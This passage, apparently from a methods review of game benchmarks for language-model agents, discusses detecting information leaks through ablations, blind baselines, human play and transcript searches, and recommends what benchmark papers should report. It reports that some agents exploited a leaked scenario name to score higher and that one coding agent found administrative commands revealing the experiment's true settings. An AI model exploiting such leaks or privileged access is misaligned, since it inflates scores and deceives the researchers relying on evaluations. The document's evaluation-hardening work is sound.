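With the board refreshed, removing the queries lowered Gemini's score by 15.0 points (95% interval 0.0 to 30.0) and GPT-5.5's by 14.3 points (1.6 to 23.8), a drop of nine games for each model. Only GPT-5.5's drop is statistically significant (p = 0.013, against 0.27 for Gemini).

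Both models had hardly ever asked for the board or the move list when the harness was already sending them, so in practice they lost only the simulator. The simulator works out which moves are legal and what position they would lead to, but it adds no fact about the current position. It also can't predict the opponent, who replied differently from the simulated line in 49.3% of comparable cases in the main test. In a game with hidden areas, a simulator could also reveal information the agent hasn't been shown. If it ran on a copy of the farm, the agent could simulate a walk in each direction and find the shop without taking a step.

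Removing the refreshes but keeping the queries lowered Gemini's performance by 13.3 points (0.0 to 25.0) and GPT-5.5's by 4.8 points (−11.1 to 19.0). The models then queried the board about once every three turns, so they still received much of the withheld information.

Both models won more games with neither aid than with only one. Chai and colleagues decline to interpret this result because there were only three games per position, and it may well be chance. With neither aid, the models won 41.7% and 38.1% of games, compared with 20.0% and 9.5% from the same positions in the original Restricted setting, which also withheld both. The main remaining differences are the prompt and the check status. Chai and colleagues conclude that most of the original drop came from the setting as a whole, not the withheld board alone, and recommend varying one aid at a time.

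### A baseline that receives no observation

One way to detect leaks is to remove the observation and see how well an agent still scores. *AutoPILOT* (2026), which describes a harness for real-time games, includes an agent that does nothing and another that sends random valid actions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the inactive agent made average progress of 0.027 and the random agent 0.258. A model that scores 0.3 on these tasks has therefore done only slightly better than random valid actions.

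To measure what a model can infer from the prompt, the command list or its own memory of the game, the designer has to run the model without the picture or description and keep everything else the same. Random actions don't measure this. Researchers often run this kind of test with questions about images. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025), GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a set of college-level problems with pictures, without seeing the pictures. The paper also trains a blind model on a benchmark's questions to expose patterns in them. Removing questions with such patterns from VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning, lowered a trained blind model's score from 44.7 to 32.0.

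Blind runs need repeating because some correct answers are lucky guesses. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a blind model passed 67 of 522 visual tasks at least once in three attempts, but passed only four all three times. One question, about what had created a "muddy channel" that rescue workers were clearing, contained enough information for the model to guess the correct answer, a flash flood.

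The wording of the prompt also affects accuracy. *MIRAGE* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 was less accurate when the prompt said the image was missing and asked for a guess than when the image was left out without mention. A designer who tests only the version with the warning may underestimate how much a model can infer from the rest of the prompt.

### Removing one field at a time

If the blind score is suspiciously high, the designer can remove the remaining fields one by one to find the source. A modality ablation is coarser because it removes everything in one format at once. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) tests each question in full, without the image, without the question text, and without either, always with the same answer options. A game benchmark could remove its picture, command list and error messages in the same way.

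Rules in the prompt are also part of what an agent is shown. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALEM, a survival game that is based on Craftax and requires agents to cooperate. On ALEM's hardest setting, Gemma 4 31B earned 0.7% of the available coordination reward when it received only the Craftax rules, and 8.8% when it also received ALEM's coordination rules and cues about particular targets during play. Because the rules and cues were added together, the comparison does not show which of them helped.

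A test that removes only one field can also miss a leak. If the shop's position is in both the command list and an error message, removing only one may not change the score. Testing combinations of fields, as Chai and colleagues did, avoids this problem. More information doesn't always raise a score. In *TALES*, training Qwen3-8B with lists of working commands greatly improved its results on two families of games but worsened them on ScienceWorld, where the lists can become enormous.

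### People playing through the agent's interface

A person who plays with exactly the information the agent receives can rule out missing information as the reason for a model's failure, as in VideoGameBench. They can also notice a clue the designer overlooked and explain how they used it. Three of ALEM's authors played as a team through an interface that showed only the information in the agents' text. On the hardest setting, they earned 22.1% of the total reward in 455 of the 10,000 allowed steps, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 15.4%.

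For *RuleSmith* (2026), which uses language models to balance the rules of a strategy game, three authors played 120 games through a text interface, with only the rulebook as instructions, and won 103. In both studies the players were authors, who knew their own game unusually well, and ALEM's result comes from a single session. People new to the game would give a fairer comparison and would be more likely to notice surprising information in the interface.

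### Searching the transcripts

The last check is to search the agent's messages for facts it had no legitimate way of knowing. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a leak found this way in its own benchmark, where agents design drones, test small batches and try to work out the hidden causes of losses. In early runs, some agents' reports were "suspiciously well informed". The software's reply to a request for the available actions included the scenario's name, such as "deployment_zone_trap_env_shift". One agent concluded from the name alone that the scenario was a trap and that conditions would shift between the game's two stages.

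Chen and colleagues then searched the final reports for the scenario names. Across the 13 affected models, between 20% and 62% of reports repeated the name. In those trials, the leak raised the drones' survival rate by an average of 18.5 points compared with runs in which the name was hidden. In the main results, which Chen and colleagues collected after fixing the leak, the best model (68.0%) scored only 16 points higher than random designs (52.0%). The size of the leak's effect is somewhat uncertain because GLM-5.1's 94% survival rate with the name is higher than the 78% to 85% that they calculate for the best possible designs.

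A search for names misses agents that used the clue without repeating it. *TALES* has a more thorough tool, which replays each transcript in the game and compares the objects an agent mentions with those that exist and those it has encountered. The researchers use it to detect mistakes, such as reaching for an object left in another room, and it could also flag an object that exists but that the agent has never seen. It could not show whether the agent learned of the object from a leak or from training. The same uncertainty applies to the parcel that Claude Fable 5 named 141 turns early in FireRed. Chen and colleagues could be more confident about the source because they had invented the scenario names.

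Searches work best alongside software that limits what can reach the agent. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) gives each model only the information its role permits, and logs every decision so researchers can check. For Mine Odyssey, Cao and colleagues run the agent's commands in a workspace without access to saved worlds, marker files or the verifier's records. Chen and colleagues had to add such a barrier after one coding agent found administrative commands that returned the experiment's true settings.

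### What to publish about an interface

*CogArena* (2026), which tests agents on psychology experiments in a web browser, has an appendix called "Run Settings and What the Model Saw". It states that screenshots were on, response deadlines were off, and each agent had at most five actions per step, 500 steps and 30 minutes per task. Chai and colleagues print a table of every command and the settings in which it works, along with their prompts and message templates. Taken together with the leaks above, these examples suggest that a benchmark paper should include:

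- the full prompt and one complete turn exactly as the model received it, including any list of actions
- every command or tool, what it returns, and whether the result includes anything an ordinary player could not perceive
- the wording of error messages, and what the agent learns when an action fails
- how much history the agent keeps, and who or what summarises it
- the limits on actions and time, and whether the game waits for the model
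- the score without an observation, the effect of removing important fields, and the number of runs behind each figure
- the transcripts, so that others can search for leaks the designers missed

The paper should also list any places where the prompt and the software disagree. Chai and colleagues found four in their own benchmark. In one, the prompt said that an agent that used too many actions in a turn would have a move forced on it, but the agent actually lost the game.
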